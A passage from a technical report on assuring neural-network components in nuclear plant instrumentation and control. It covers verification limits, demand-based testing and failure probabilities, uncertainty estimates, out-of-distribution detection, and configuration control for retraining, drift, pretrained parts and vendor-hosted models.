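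To show that a plant stays safe indefinitely, verifiers can look for a set of safe states that it never leaves. If they prove that one step from any state in the set always leads to a state in the set, the same holds for every later step. Fink and colleagues report that finding such sets for large non-linear networks is still a research problem.

There seems to be no published proof of this kind for a network that controls or protects a power reactor. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023) describes the closest industrial example, a neural network controller for a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network imitates a slower, optimising controller. One question was whether the fans could reach a given range of speeds. The researchers could ask a verifier to prove that the speed always stays outside that range, and a counterexample would be an input that produces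 a speed within it. This checks a single response of the controller, not the temperature of the water over the following hour.

### Fire has no specification

Image-based fire detection can't be fully specified, because nobody can list all the possible images that show a fire. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK nuclear regulator, describes the lack of a specification of expected behaviour as a general characteristic of current AI applications that limits testing too.

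Researchers usually prove a narrower property of vision models called local robustness. They take one photograph with a known label and prove that the model still gives that label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A common limit is 2 out of 255 brightness steps, which most people would not notice.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers for the competition by a method meant to make such proofs easier. One of them labelled 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but the winning tool could prove robustness for only 60 per cent. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on 14 per cent. Training for robustness to larger changes also reduces accuracy. Another network labelled 84 per cent of images correctly when trained for changes of 2 steps, but only 57 per cent when trained for changes of 8 steps.

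These proofs also apply only to the photographs used in them. Proving that a detector recognises 10,000 pictures of fires despite small changes in brightness would not show that it will recognise the next fire. Changes that look trivial to people can also alter pixel values a lot. In one set of competition problems about cameras on indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A camera on a fire-watch cart will move much further if someone bumps the cart.

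Gauge reading falls between the pressure and fire cases, because a dial has a simple geometry and the needle's angle determines the correct reading. One problem in the competition suggests how to use this geometry. One network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network whose inputs are five numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

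For a gauge, a program could draw the dial from the needle position, the camera angle and the lighting. The reading would have to be within 0.1 megapascals of the correct value for every combination of the three. The proof would cover every dial the program can draw, but not cracked glass or reflections that the program leaves out. Verifiers would have to look for those in the control room with a real camera.

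## Validation and the probability of failure

Validating the finished system includes photographing a real dial in the plant's control room. For a protection function, the probability of failure on demand is the hardest thing to validate.

### Where the number is used

A probabilistic risk assessment needs a failure probability for everything it models. In the usual approach, as the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describes it, analysts assign one to each hardware component and work out how that component's failure affects the surrounding system. In the earlier example, the pressure reaches the trip setpoint once in 10 years. If the plant's target is no more than one missed trip in 100,000 years, the trip may fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Voting does not help when all four channels run the same network, because the copies fail together, so the network alone has to meet the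 1 in 10,000 limit.

US licensing of digital systems relies on deterministic engineering criteria, according to the NRC, so an applicant can complete much of the licensing process without a failure probability. Adelard describes a two-part approach in the UK, in which developers show that they followed accepted standards from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors examine whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. Adelard expects both parts to be weaker for a learned model, because there is little settled good practice for training and assessors can often only test the trained model from outside.

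### Software had no agreed method either

A program does not wear out, and given the same inputs from the same starting state, it either always fails or never does. Its failure probability is therefore the chance that the next demand is one it gets wrong. This depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system will receive in service. For example, a trip program that fails on every demand that follows a coolant pump failure, and on no others, has a failure probability of 0.3 at a plant where 30 per cent of demands follow a pump failure, and 0.01 at a plant where 1 per cent do.

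The same is true of a frozen model. Its errors are systematic in principle, but Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can list the inputs that cause them.

Analysts disagreed about how to estimate the probability of failure for ordinary software long before anyone proposed neural networks for nuclear safety systems. An NRC research report found "no consensus state-of-the-art methods" for quantifying the reliability of digital systems. One of several proposed methods, described by Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, combines direct and indirect evidence to estimate how often a software module fails to act on demand.

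Operating experience has not settled the probability of failure. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) searched the 1,580 event reports that US plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 digital failures, 20 of them related to software. A broader industry database for 1997 to 2023 yielded 636 possible digital failures, but the cause was unknown for 61 per cent of those that involved software.

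The larger problem is that neither database consistently records how often the equipment worked. Twenty failures would mean a failure probability of 1 in 500 if there were 10,000 demands, but 1 in 500,000 if there were 10 million. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are not yet good enough for routine reliability estimates. The full study, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), lists robust estimates for digital components among the open challenges.

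### Thirty thousand demands without a failure

Testing can put an upper limit on the failure probability without any theory of how software fails. Let p be the chance that the system fails on a random demand. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester wants a run so long that a system with failure probability p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing it:

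(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p.

| Failure probability to support | Failure-free demands needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

If one simulated demand takes a minute, a single computer can run 30,000 in three weeks. The method also does not require anyone to understand the system's internal logic, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

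If the system fails once, the tester needs about 47,400 demands in total to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. The developers will probably want to fix the fault instead, but then the count goes back to zero. Retraining can change a network's answer to any input, so the tests the old model passed are not evidence about the new one. Adelard likewise expects developers to repeat all the testing after each change.

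### The kind of demand that nobody tested

The formula is valid only if the test demands come from the operational profile. Suppose a network passes 30,000 demands, but 1 per cent of real demands are of a kind that the tests left out. Nothing is known about those, so the tester has to allow for the network failing on all of them:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101

The supported limit has gone from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

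| Share of real demands missing from the tests | Supported limit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 100 |

Another million tests of the same kinds would not change the last row, but 299 failure-free tests of the missing kind would limit its failure probability to 1 in 100. That would bring the overall limit back to about 1 in 5,000, at 90 per cent confidence because two separate 95 per cent claims now have to hold. Closing a gap in the tests therefore takes few extra tests once someone has noticed it. It is harder to show that less than 0.01 per cent of future demands will be of a kind that nobody thought of.

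Conventional software has this problem too, but a reviewer can often see from its code that an untested case follows the same path as a tested one. Adelard points out that a learned model's output is often an irregular function of its inputs, so success on two neighbouring inputs is weak evidence about the inputs between them.

### Accidents come from simulators

Real demands are far too rare to provide enough tests. If each of the 94 US reactors has one high-pressure demand every 10 years, the fleet would need about 3,200 years to produce 30,000 demands. Testers therefore have to simulate nearly all the demands, and the simulation can go wrong in two ways.

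The results of simulated tests depend on the choice of scenarios and on the simulator's physics. Engineers decide how often a simulated pump stops or a valve sticks, and they can include only events they have thought of. The physics can also be wrong. For example, if the simulator gets the relation between the measurements and the pressure wrong by 0.4 megapascals when a steam valve closes quickly, a network that learned from it can pass all 30,000 simulated tests and still make the same error in the plant.

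Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, distinguish two sets of uncertainties. A physics simulation is uncertain because of its input parameters, numerical approximations and any physics it leaves out. A learned model adds uncertainty from noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable architecture and the randomness of training. Most earlier nuclear studies that used a learned model as a fast substitute for a physics code ignored this added uncertainty, especially when the model was a deep network.

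Designers can allow for a simulator error if they know how large it can be. If experiments show that the simulated pressure is always within 0.15 megapascals of the measured one, and the network is always within 0.1 megapascals of the simulator, the total error is at most 0.25 megapascals. Lowering the setpoint from 16.5 to 16.25 megapascals would cover it, but would remove a quarter of the margin to normal pressure. This works only for the conditions that the experiments covered, which do not include severe accidents in a full-size plant.

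### What happens outside the training range

In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a network on conditions that differed from its training data. The work, led from Idaho National Laboratory, used a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a small sodium-cooled reactor. In each simulated accident, one of the two coolant pumps slows down and a control system speeds up the other. The network estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which is generally impossible to measure, from the total coolant flow and the temperature above the core. An estimate within 10 °C counted as correct.

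The researchers trained the network on 125 accidents, with fuel temperatures from 606 to 698 °C, and tested it on three sets of 255:

| Test set | Fuel temperatures | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 606–698 °C | 84 per cent |
| Colder | 605–630 °C | 76 per cent |
| Hotter | 606–728 °C | 79 per cent |

The colder set exceeds the training range of each quantity only slightly, but it contains different combinations of values, such as a high flow with a low temperature above the core. An alarm that checked each measurement against its own range would miss most of these combinations.

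The drop in accuracy is uncertain because the study's tables contradict one another for the colder and hotter sets, with one entry for each set implying no errors. The researchers also did not try to build an accurate network, because they wanted to test a method for catching its errors.

Each set contains 510,000 estimates because the simulation recorded 2,000 moments in each accident. Successive moments in one accident are nearly identical, and a reactor experiences whole accidents, so each set counts as only about 255 demands in the failure-free formula. Even a set with no failures would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 85 on the probability of failure, whereas 510,000 independent tests would support a limit of about 6 in a million.

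Real reactor data can also cover a narrow range of conditions. Wu and colleagues used measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, to predict how the neutron flux varies along the height of the core. One input is the position of the control rods. The rods can travel about 600 millimetres, but the records cover only about 100 millimetres of that range, and unevenly. The models' predictions were close to the measurements for an operating cycle left out of training. This is good evidence that the models are accurate when the reactor runs as usual, but almost no evidence that they are accurate for rod positions in the other 500 millimetres.

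### Error bars and what they assume

Many methods attach an uncertainty to each estimate, so that a channel could report 16.2 ± 0.3 megapascals instead of 16.2. The designer could then make the channel trip whenever the upper end of the range passes the setpoint. Each method relies on an assumption:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The spread among several networks that started training from different random values | The networks disagree where they are wrong |
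| Gaussian process | The distance from the training examples | The true relation is as smooth as the designer's formula implies |
| Conformal prediction | The errors on cases kept out of training | New cases are of the same kind as those cases |

Ensembles are simple to build, but members trained on the same data can all make the same error. If five networks were trained only on pressures up to 16.0 megapascals, their outputs might all level off between 16.19 and 16.21 when the true pressure is 16.8. The spread of 0.02 megapascals would then greatly understate the error of about 0.6.

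A Gaussian process treats the outputs at nearby inputs as related, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. In the simplest case, with one exact training example at distance d and a length scale ℓ, the uncertainty (as a standard deviation) is

σ × √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where σ is the uncertainty before seeing any data. Take σ as 1 megapascal and d as 0.8. With a length scale of 0.5 megapascals, the uncertainty is 0.96, so the model is admitting that it knows almost nothing. With a length scale of 5, it is 0.16. The example is the same in both cases and only the assumed smoothness differs. Designers usually fit the length scale to the training data, which cannot show whether the relation changes abruptly somewhere else.

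Conformal prediction makes the weakest assumption about the model, since it works with any model at all. In its basic form:

1. Keep 999 cases out of training.
2. Measure the model's error on each, and sort the errors by size.
3. Take the 950th, say 0.08 megapascals.
4. Report every new estimate as ± 0.08.

If the new case is of the same kind as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 950th. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. It does not hold when the old cases come from years of normal operation and the new one is an accident.

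The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 1 per cent of cases are accidents and the range is wrong in every one, the overall coverage can still be 95 per cent. The method still needs a lot of data, because a range that misses only 1 case in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-back cases.

Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier use of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. They compared these methods on 1,000 artificial data points that were ten times noisier in the middle of the range than at the ends. The Gaussian process and basic conformal prediction gave error bars of nearly constant width, too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. Ensembles did much better, as did a version of conformal prediction in which a second model predicts the size of the error. No method was best on both these data and the SAFARI-1 data, where ensembles gave the narrowest ranges. Wu and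 colleagues warn that ensembles may understate the uncertainty where the data vary a lot.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Instead of widening the error bars, a plant can refuse to use the model when its input looks unfamiliar. The Idaho researchers' detector, DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation), compares each new input, together with the network's answer, with nearby training examples. If an example differs from the new case only by d degrees in one temperature, then at the wider of the researchers' two settings its similarity is

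0.2^(d/10)

An identical example scores 1, one 4.3 °C away scores 0.5, and one 10 °C away scores 0.2. The detector multiplies the average score of three examples by the network's accuracy in training (which the researchers set to 1 for their trials) and accepts the answer if the product is at least 0.5. An engineer can look up the three examples to see why the detector accepted an answer, which is an advantage over most error bars.

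At this setting, the detector accepted none of the network's wrong estimates in any of the three test sets. But it also rejected many correct estimates, so the network could be used less often. It accepted 75 per cent of all estimates in the familiar set, 41 per cent in the colder set and 32 per cent in the hotter set. In another trial, the sensor above the core drifted upwards by 0.1 °C per second during an accident. The detector rejected all 1,310 wrong estimates and 376 of the 691 correct ones.

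However, about 500 wrong estimates got through when the researchers took the settings that gave the best results on the training accidents and applied them to new accidents of the same sort. They suggest choosing more cautious settings than the optimum.

If a detector for a trip function catches 90 per cent of the unfamiliar demands, and the channel votes to trip whenever it catches one, the untested 1 per cent shrinks to 0.1 per cent and the supported limit improves from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. But justifying the 90 per cent takes a sample of unfamiliar demands, which the testers lacked. They can leave known kinds of accident out of the training and see whether the detector notices them, though this gives little evidence about kinds nobody has imagined.

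The answer can also be wrong when the input is familiar. If the simulator's physics is wrong, the training examples are wrong too, and the detector will accept a wrong answer because it matches them. The same happens if several sensors fail in a way that imitates normal operation. The researchers have not yet tested DARE on inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and it applies only to models without memory.

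The plant's response to a rejection also matters. If the channel trips, every unusual but harmless condition risks a shutdown. If it falls back on a conventional calculation, that calculation has to work in the strangest conditions, and a designer who has one that good may not need the network.

### From a similarity score to a failure probability

Shorthill and colleagues also tried to turn DARE's score into a reliability figure, at first by treating one minus the score as a failure rate per demand. With perfect accuracy in training and an average similarity of 0.95, the estimated reliability falls below 1 per cent after 100 demands. They found this unsatisfactory, partly because software does not degrade with use.

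The fall is to be expected if the figure means the chance of getting through all 100 demands without a failure, because a system that fails on 5 per cent of demands has only a 0.6 per cent chance of doing that. The weak step is the assumption that a similarity of 0.95 means a 5 per cent chance of failure.

Their preferred formula keeps that assumption:

reliability = accuracy in training × average similarity

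With the same figures, this gives 0.95 however many demands there are. But the similarity depends on a setting that the user chooses. Three training examples that are each 4.3 °C away score 0.5 at the wider setting and 0.06 at the narrower one, with no change to the network, the data or the plant. A true failure probability could not depend on such a setting. To treat the score as a probability, somebody would have to show that about 95 per cent of the estimates with a score of 0.95 are correct, and the study does not show this. The authors say the formula may be incomplete and recommend using the score to judge individual estimates as they arrive, which seems the better use for it.

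### "No method exists"

In September 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that "no method exists" for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. They added that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety.

Taken literally, this is too strong, because anyone can run 30,000 simulated demands through a frozen network with five inputs and calculate an upper limit on its failure probability. The network has no changing internal state that would multiply the cases to test. A proof can help even more. Suppose verifiers have proved that a network's estimate is safe whenever its measurements are within 0.02 megapascals of the true pressure. The network can then fail only if a measurement is further off than that or the processor runs the network incorrectly. Plants have decades of records on how often transmitters drift, which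 can help estimate the probability of such measurement errors.

The statement was a fair description, though, of what a regulator can accept for a general AI component, and it still is. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at the NRC, wrote in 2025 that there were very few quantitative measures of how well a learned model has been verified and validated, and that their own framework was tentative. The first phase of an international exercise run by the Nuclear Energy Agency, on predicting when boiling stops cooling the fuel properly, drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions but left uncertainty for the second phase. In March 2026, Adelard still expected difficulties with assurance to limit the reliability that anyone can claim for an AI component. The tools have improved since 2024, but nobody has produced an agreed way to show that the test demands match the real ones, and without that the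 other numbers have little support.

### A modest claim and a strong conventional system

One reply is that a learned model may not need an impressive number. To support a failure probability of 1 in 10, a tester needs only 29 failure-free demands. The claim also survives a poor operational profile. If 1 per cent of real demands are missing from the tests, the limit becomes

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.109

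or about 1 in 9. The same gap that made a claim of 1 in 10,000 a hundred times worse hardly affects this one.

A conventional trip that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands can provide most of the protection alongside a neural network that fails on 1 in 10. If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on 1 in 100,000 demands. Without evidence of independence, the conservative estimate for both failing is 1 in 10,000, because the network might fail on every demand that defeats the conventional trip. The safety case can still rest on the conventional trip alone, provided the network cannot block it.

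The reply works particularly well for a learned controller with conventional protection around it. With the conventional trip described above, the controller could push the pressure to the setpoint once in 10 years and still meet the target. By the failure-free formula, 30 reactor-years without such an event would support that rate at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty similar plants could collect the evidence in a year, although a year of data would reveal little about the effects of sensor ageing. Supporting a rate of one event in 10,000 years would take 30,000 reactor-years without an event.

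Adelard's analysis shows where the reply is weaker. UK plants must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and if a conventional system already does the job well, it may be hard to argue that adding a learned model reduces the risk further. If no conventional system can do the job, there may be no strong backup for the model, and its failures are also harder to notice. The best uses for a learned model fall between these two cases, such as optimising a process within limits that simple equipment can enforce.

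Even then, the model has to be accurate enough to be useful. A camera system that misread 1 gauge in 10 would produce 300 wrong readings a day from 3,000 gauges, and staff would soon go back to reading the gauges themselves.

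## Configuration control, retraining and bought-in models

Evidence that a camera system reads gauges accurately applies only to the version that engineers tested. Configuration management is the set of controls that keeps the installed version the same as the tested one. Al Rashdan and colleagues describe two errors it should prevent: modifying the wrong version of the software, and modifying the right version without testing enough to find any mistakes the change introduced.

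### What a baseline has to hold

The US nuclear industry's usual standard for configuration management is IEEE 828. Regulatory Guide 1.169, the NRC's *Configuration Management Plans for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013), endorses the 2005 edition, although IEEE (2012) had already published a newer edition that covers whole systems as well as software. The standard groups the work into seven areas: identifying the items, controlling changes, recording the status of each version, reviews, interfaces, vendors, and release. For safety software, the NRC does not endorse the clause that lets a project leave out requirements that seem not to apply to it.

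A configuration baseline is the approved, identified set of items that defines a system. Responsible managers have reviewed it, and any change to it must go through change control. The guide's list of items includes data files, libraries, test cases, test results and the exact versions of development tools such as compilers, even though a compiler never runs in the plant. A learned model needs no new category, because its parameters are configuration data and its training program is a development tool.

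For the gauge reader, the baseline might hold:

| Item | What the plant records |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The exact file, including how many digits it stores |
| Data and labels | Every photograph, its correct reading, and whether it served for training or testing |
| Preprocessing | The code that crops, resizes and brightens each photograph |
| Training code | The architecture, the error measure and all settings |
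| Seeds | The random starting values and the order of the examples |
| Libraries | The exact version of each one |
| Hardware | The processors used for training and in service, the camera and its lens |
| Test results | The cases, the limits, the results and who accepted them |
| Assumed conditions | The dial types, the camera positions and the lighting |

The plant needs only some of these to run the model, but it needs the rest to build a successor or investigate an error. If the plant has lost the old seed and settings, nobody can tell whether a retrained version differs because of the new photographs or chance.

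Engineers can protect each file with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The code changes if even one parameter changes.

### Which changes need the NRC's approval

A regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines whether a US plant must ask the NRC before it makes a change. Under the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change is a modification to the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The plant can go ahead alone if its technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. It must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would:

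- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the plant's safety analysis

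If the plant makes a change without a licence amendment, it must write down why no amendment was necessary. It keeps the records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends, and it reports its changes to the NRC at least every 24 months. The rule determines only who has to approve a change, and the plant must still verify it.

Retraining a vision system is much more like a design change than like recalibrating a transmitter, although Al Rashdan and colleagues list it among the system's maintenance functions. A technician recalibrating a transmitter makes one or two adjustments with known effects, within limits the designers set, whereas retraining can replace every parameter. Criterion III of the quality assurance rules requires controls on design changes to be commensurate with those on the original design. Retraining would be comparable to recalibration for a model that could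 adjust only one brightness setting within fixed limits.

### New lamps in the control room

Electricians replace the fluorescent tubes in a control room with LED panels. Because the work order doesn't mention instrumentation, people may not think of the gauge-reading model until it starts to misread. If the baseline lists the lighting as an assumed condition, whoever plans the work can warn the model's engineers before the change.

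The simplest possible gauge reader shows what retraining can do. Software measures the needle's position x in the photograph, converted to megapascals, and the model multiplies it by a single parameter w. Under the old lamps x is exact, so w is 1. The new lamps cast a shadow beside the needle, and at the normal pressure of 15.5 megapascals x comes out as 15.8. Because the plant is running normally, all the new photographs show normal pressure. An engineer retrains the model on them alone, and w becomes

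15.5 / 15.8 = 0.981

The model now reads the control room dials correctly at normal pressure. But it also reads dials in rooms that still have the old lamps:

| True reading, old lamps | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.77 |
| 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.21 |
| 17.0 | 17.0 | 16.68 |

All the readings depend on the same parameter, so a correction for one room introduces an error in every other.

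Developers would normally train the network on a mix of the new photographs and the old, and a network with millions of parameters can learn to treat the two kinds of lighting differently. But training may change any of those parameters, and nothing limits the effect to photographs like the new ones. In ordinary software, by contrast, a reviewer can often show from the code that a correction applies only under one condition.

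Overall accuracy can hide such side effects. If the old and new models each misread 30 of the 1,500 test photographs, both are 98 per cent accurate. But 20 of the new model's errors might be on photographs that the old model read correctly, and 15 of those might show the same dial. Verifiers therefore have to compare the two versions photograph by photograph.

A controlled change could run like this:

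1. Operators read the dials themselves from the day the lamps change.
2. Engineers set spare gauges to known values from 12 to 18 megapascals and photograph them under the new lamps. A second person checks the labels.
3. Developers retrain the model from the baselined code and record every item in the baseline again, as version 2.
4. Independent verifiers run version 2 on all 1,500 old test photographs and on at least 299 new ones, which is enough to support an error rate below 1 in 100 if it reads them all correctly. They also repeat the tests for response time and for blank or frozen images.
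5. Engineers re-examine the safety analysis and write the 50.59 evaluation.
6. The plant's configuration control board approves the release.
7. Version 2 runs alongside the operators for a month, while their readings remain the official ones.

The last step is what the IAEA calls parallel deployment, in which the new system runs alongside people doing the same task. Its mistakes then have no consequences, and a disagreement sometimes reveals a mistake by the people. Evidence about parts that have not changed, such as the camera's resistance to earthquakes, still applies.

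The NRC allows several levels of approval authority, as long as the level suits the item's importance to safety and how close the item is to release. A lead developer might approve changes to an experimental version, but not to the version that goes into the control room.

This change would probably not need the NRC's prior approval if the technical specifications stay the same and version 2 is no more likely to misread than version 1. The criterion about malfunctions with a new kind of result needs the most thought, because a model could misread all four pressure dials in the same way, where a person might misread one. Version 1 could do that too, so the plant should have addressed it when it first installed the model. Plants can use NRC guidance on common cause failure for this evaluation, and may leave out such a failure if its likelihood is sufficiently low. For a learned model, that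 judgement would have to rest on the design and the tests, since there is no agreed way to calculate the likelihood.

To roll back, the plant has to reinstall version 1 and put back the old lamps, or return to manual reading, because version 1 was never trained to read dials under LED lamps. Version 1 also needs its own preprocessing code, because nobody has tested its parameters with another version's preprocessing. Every logged reading should carry the version number, so that if version 2 turns out to be faulty after ten days at 3,000 readings a day, staff can identify the 30,000 entries they have to reconsider.

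### Learning in service, or falling behind

Online learning conflicts with change control because each update creates a new, untested version of the model. A gauge reader that learned from each reading would go through 3,000 versions a day. Saving the parameters after every update would make these versions traceable, but they would still be unapproved.

Configuration control can allow some values to change during operation. A filter that averages the last ten readings constantly changes its stored values, but engineers don't file change requests for this, because the approved design fixes how the values change and what they can do. The same argument could cover an estimator that adjusts one constant by at most 0.1 megapascals. Verifiers can calculate the largest error the adjustment can cause, approve the rule and its limit together, and treat the constant as part of the system's state. They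 usually have no comparable limit for a network that can adjust thousands of parameters.

Models that train on their own outputs can also reinforce their mistakes. If a model that reads gauges misreads 15.1 as 15.5 and then trains on that reading as a label, each repetition strengthens the mistake. The IAEA warns of such loops and advises involving a person in the process.

Freezing the model avoids all this, but the plant keeps changing. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two kinds of drift. In data drift, the original data no longer represent the model's inputs in service, as with the new lamps or a film of dust on the lens. In model drift, the model no longer represents the underlying relationship. For example, if technicians fit a dial with a different scale, a needle at the same angle means a different pressure. In an office example from the IAEA, a model that sorts condition reports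 by priority gets worse as experienced staff leave and their successors write differently.

Replacement parts can cause drift too. Al Rashdan and colleagues cite a figure that, on average across the industry, about 20 per cent of identifiable plant equipment is no longer on the market. When a camera fails and its replacement has a different sensor, the photographs change, as they did with the lamps.

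Software can monitor data drift by tracking simple properties such as average brightness. Detecting model drift takes correct answers, so people have to keep reading some of the dials. If the model's error rate has risen from 1 to 3 per cent and staff check 50 of its readings a week, they would expect to find 12 errors in 400 checks over eight weeks, compared with 4 at the old rate. An alarm set at 9 errors would catch the rise about 85 per cent of the time, and would give a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed. Two months is a long time to use a model whose error rate has tripled, and 200 checks a week would cut it to two weeks. The plant has to weigh the labour of checking against the labour the model saves.

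### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can approve specified kinds of change to a model in advance, which is a middle course between freezing the model and letting it change freely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for this, which covers medical devices. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

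The plan has three parts, which would transfer to the gauge reader fairly directly:

| Part | Contents | For the gauge reader |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining on photographs of the same dials under different lighting |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | The seven steps above, with numerical limits |
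| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Errors on dials in other rooms, and the comparison that would find them |

A new type of dial would fall outside this plan and need a fresh review.

Under such a scheme, the regulator approves a procedure without seeing the models it will produce, so it relies heavily on the tests. Repeated attempts make the tests weaker, because each one gives a poor model another chance to pass. A test at 95 per cent confidence passes a model at the limit of acceptability 5 per cent of the time. If a plant retrained 20 times and every version were at that limit, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64 per cent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test photographs.

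An advance plan suits gauge reading well because engineers can photograph a gauge at known settings whenever they like. It suits a pressure trip much less, because the test cases come mostly from a simulator and successive versions could pass with the same undetected weakness.

No nuclear regulator seems to have an equivalent for learned models. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC mention a "pre-determined change control and notification process" in their 2024 paper, but do not say what it would contain. In the closest working precedent, the NRC has since 1988 let plants recalculate certain core limits for each new fuel load without a licence amendment, provided they use methods the agency has already approved and send it the results. A plant could similarly ask the NRC for a licence amendment approving a procedure for retraining a model. Later versions produced under that procedure might then count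 as part of the approved design, though no applicant appears to have tested this.

The NRC's July 2026 licensing package would loosen 50.59 in two ways. First, plants could use calculated risk to show that a change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction. This requires a credible risk figure, which a learned model lacks. Second, plants could change their methods of evaluation without prior review if they adopted an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. This resembles the medical scheme, since the agency would accept a process instead of reviewing each result. But it covers the modelling and simulation behind a safety analysis, so it might help with a learned substitute for a physics code but would not help with a gauge reader. Comments closed on 31 August, according to the American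 Nuclear Society.

### Public data and pretrained parts

The makers of public image collections and feature extractors can revise them without telling the plant. A training script that downloads the latest version can fetch a different file from one month to the next, even if the file name stays the same. Some collections are only lists of web addresses, so images disappear when their owners delete them.

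Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend recording the initial version and protecting it from unauthorised changes. In practice, the plant keeps its own copy and disconnects the training computer from the public source. This prevents silent changes but also blocks corrections. If the makers of a collection find 500 wrong labels, or the developers of a library fix a serious bug, the plant's copy still has the fault. Somebody has to follow the notices and decide whether each correction justifies a change.

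A controlled copy can still be a poor product. For safety-related use, the plant also needs commercial-grade dedication, the US process for accepting an item that was not made under a nuclear quality programme. The item must have no requirements unique to nuclear facilities, must have uses elsewhere, and must be something a buyer can order from the maker's published description. Dedication has two steps. A technical evaluation establishes what the item must be like, and acceptance methods give reasonable assurance that the delivered item matches. The buyer looks at three kinds of characteristic:

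| Characteristic | A camera | A pretrained feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Size, connectors, power supply | File format and hash |
| Performance | Resolution and frame rate in the plant's lighting | Accuracy of the finished gauge reader |
| Dependability | Failure history and the maker's quality controls | How the developers chose data, trained and tested |

The last cell is the difficult one because a high-quality development process is itself a critical characteristic of commercial software, and the maker of a public model may have published little about its data, failed attempts or tests. Al Rashdan and colleagues would let a buyer compensate with extensive operating experience and, if necessary, extra analyses, tests or inspections. But even a million downloads may provide little relevant operating experience, since most users apply the model to other tasks, often in modified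 form, and few report its failures.

Extra tests help more, but they apply to the finished gauge reader and provide little evidence about the feature extractor in a new role. Al Rashdan and colleagues see an advantage in dedicating software once and then applying it to several uses. That works for the code and the controlled data, but accuracy has to be established again for each use, because a feature extractor that works well for dials may work badly for smoke.

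The plant can avoid much of this by training a model from random starting values on its own photographs, though the model will be somewhat less accurate. A pressure estimator with 1,281 parameters needs no pretrained part. But if in-house developers built the first version as a research project without quality controls, they may have to start again under an approved programme. They could keep what they learned but not the software they wrote, which for a learned model would presumably include the parameters.

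### Models on a vendor's computers

With a hosted model, the plant sends questions over a network and never holds a copy of the model. The vendor can change the parameters, the hidden instructions that accompany each question, the filters on the answers or the server software, and any of these changes can affect what a technician reads. Contracts sometimes fix the model version, but that may not cover the other parts, and the vendor can retire the version on its own schedule.

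The NRC's guide calls for control of the exact version and build number of bought software in a safety system. A hosted model that the vendor can alter cannot meet this, however accurate it is. The IAEA suggests that plants may find cloud-based monitoring more acceptable than cloud-based control. It also notes that developers of cloud systems often package software in containers with the libraries and settings it needs, which makes results easier to reproduce. A plant gets this benefit only if it holds the container.

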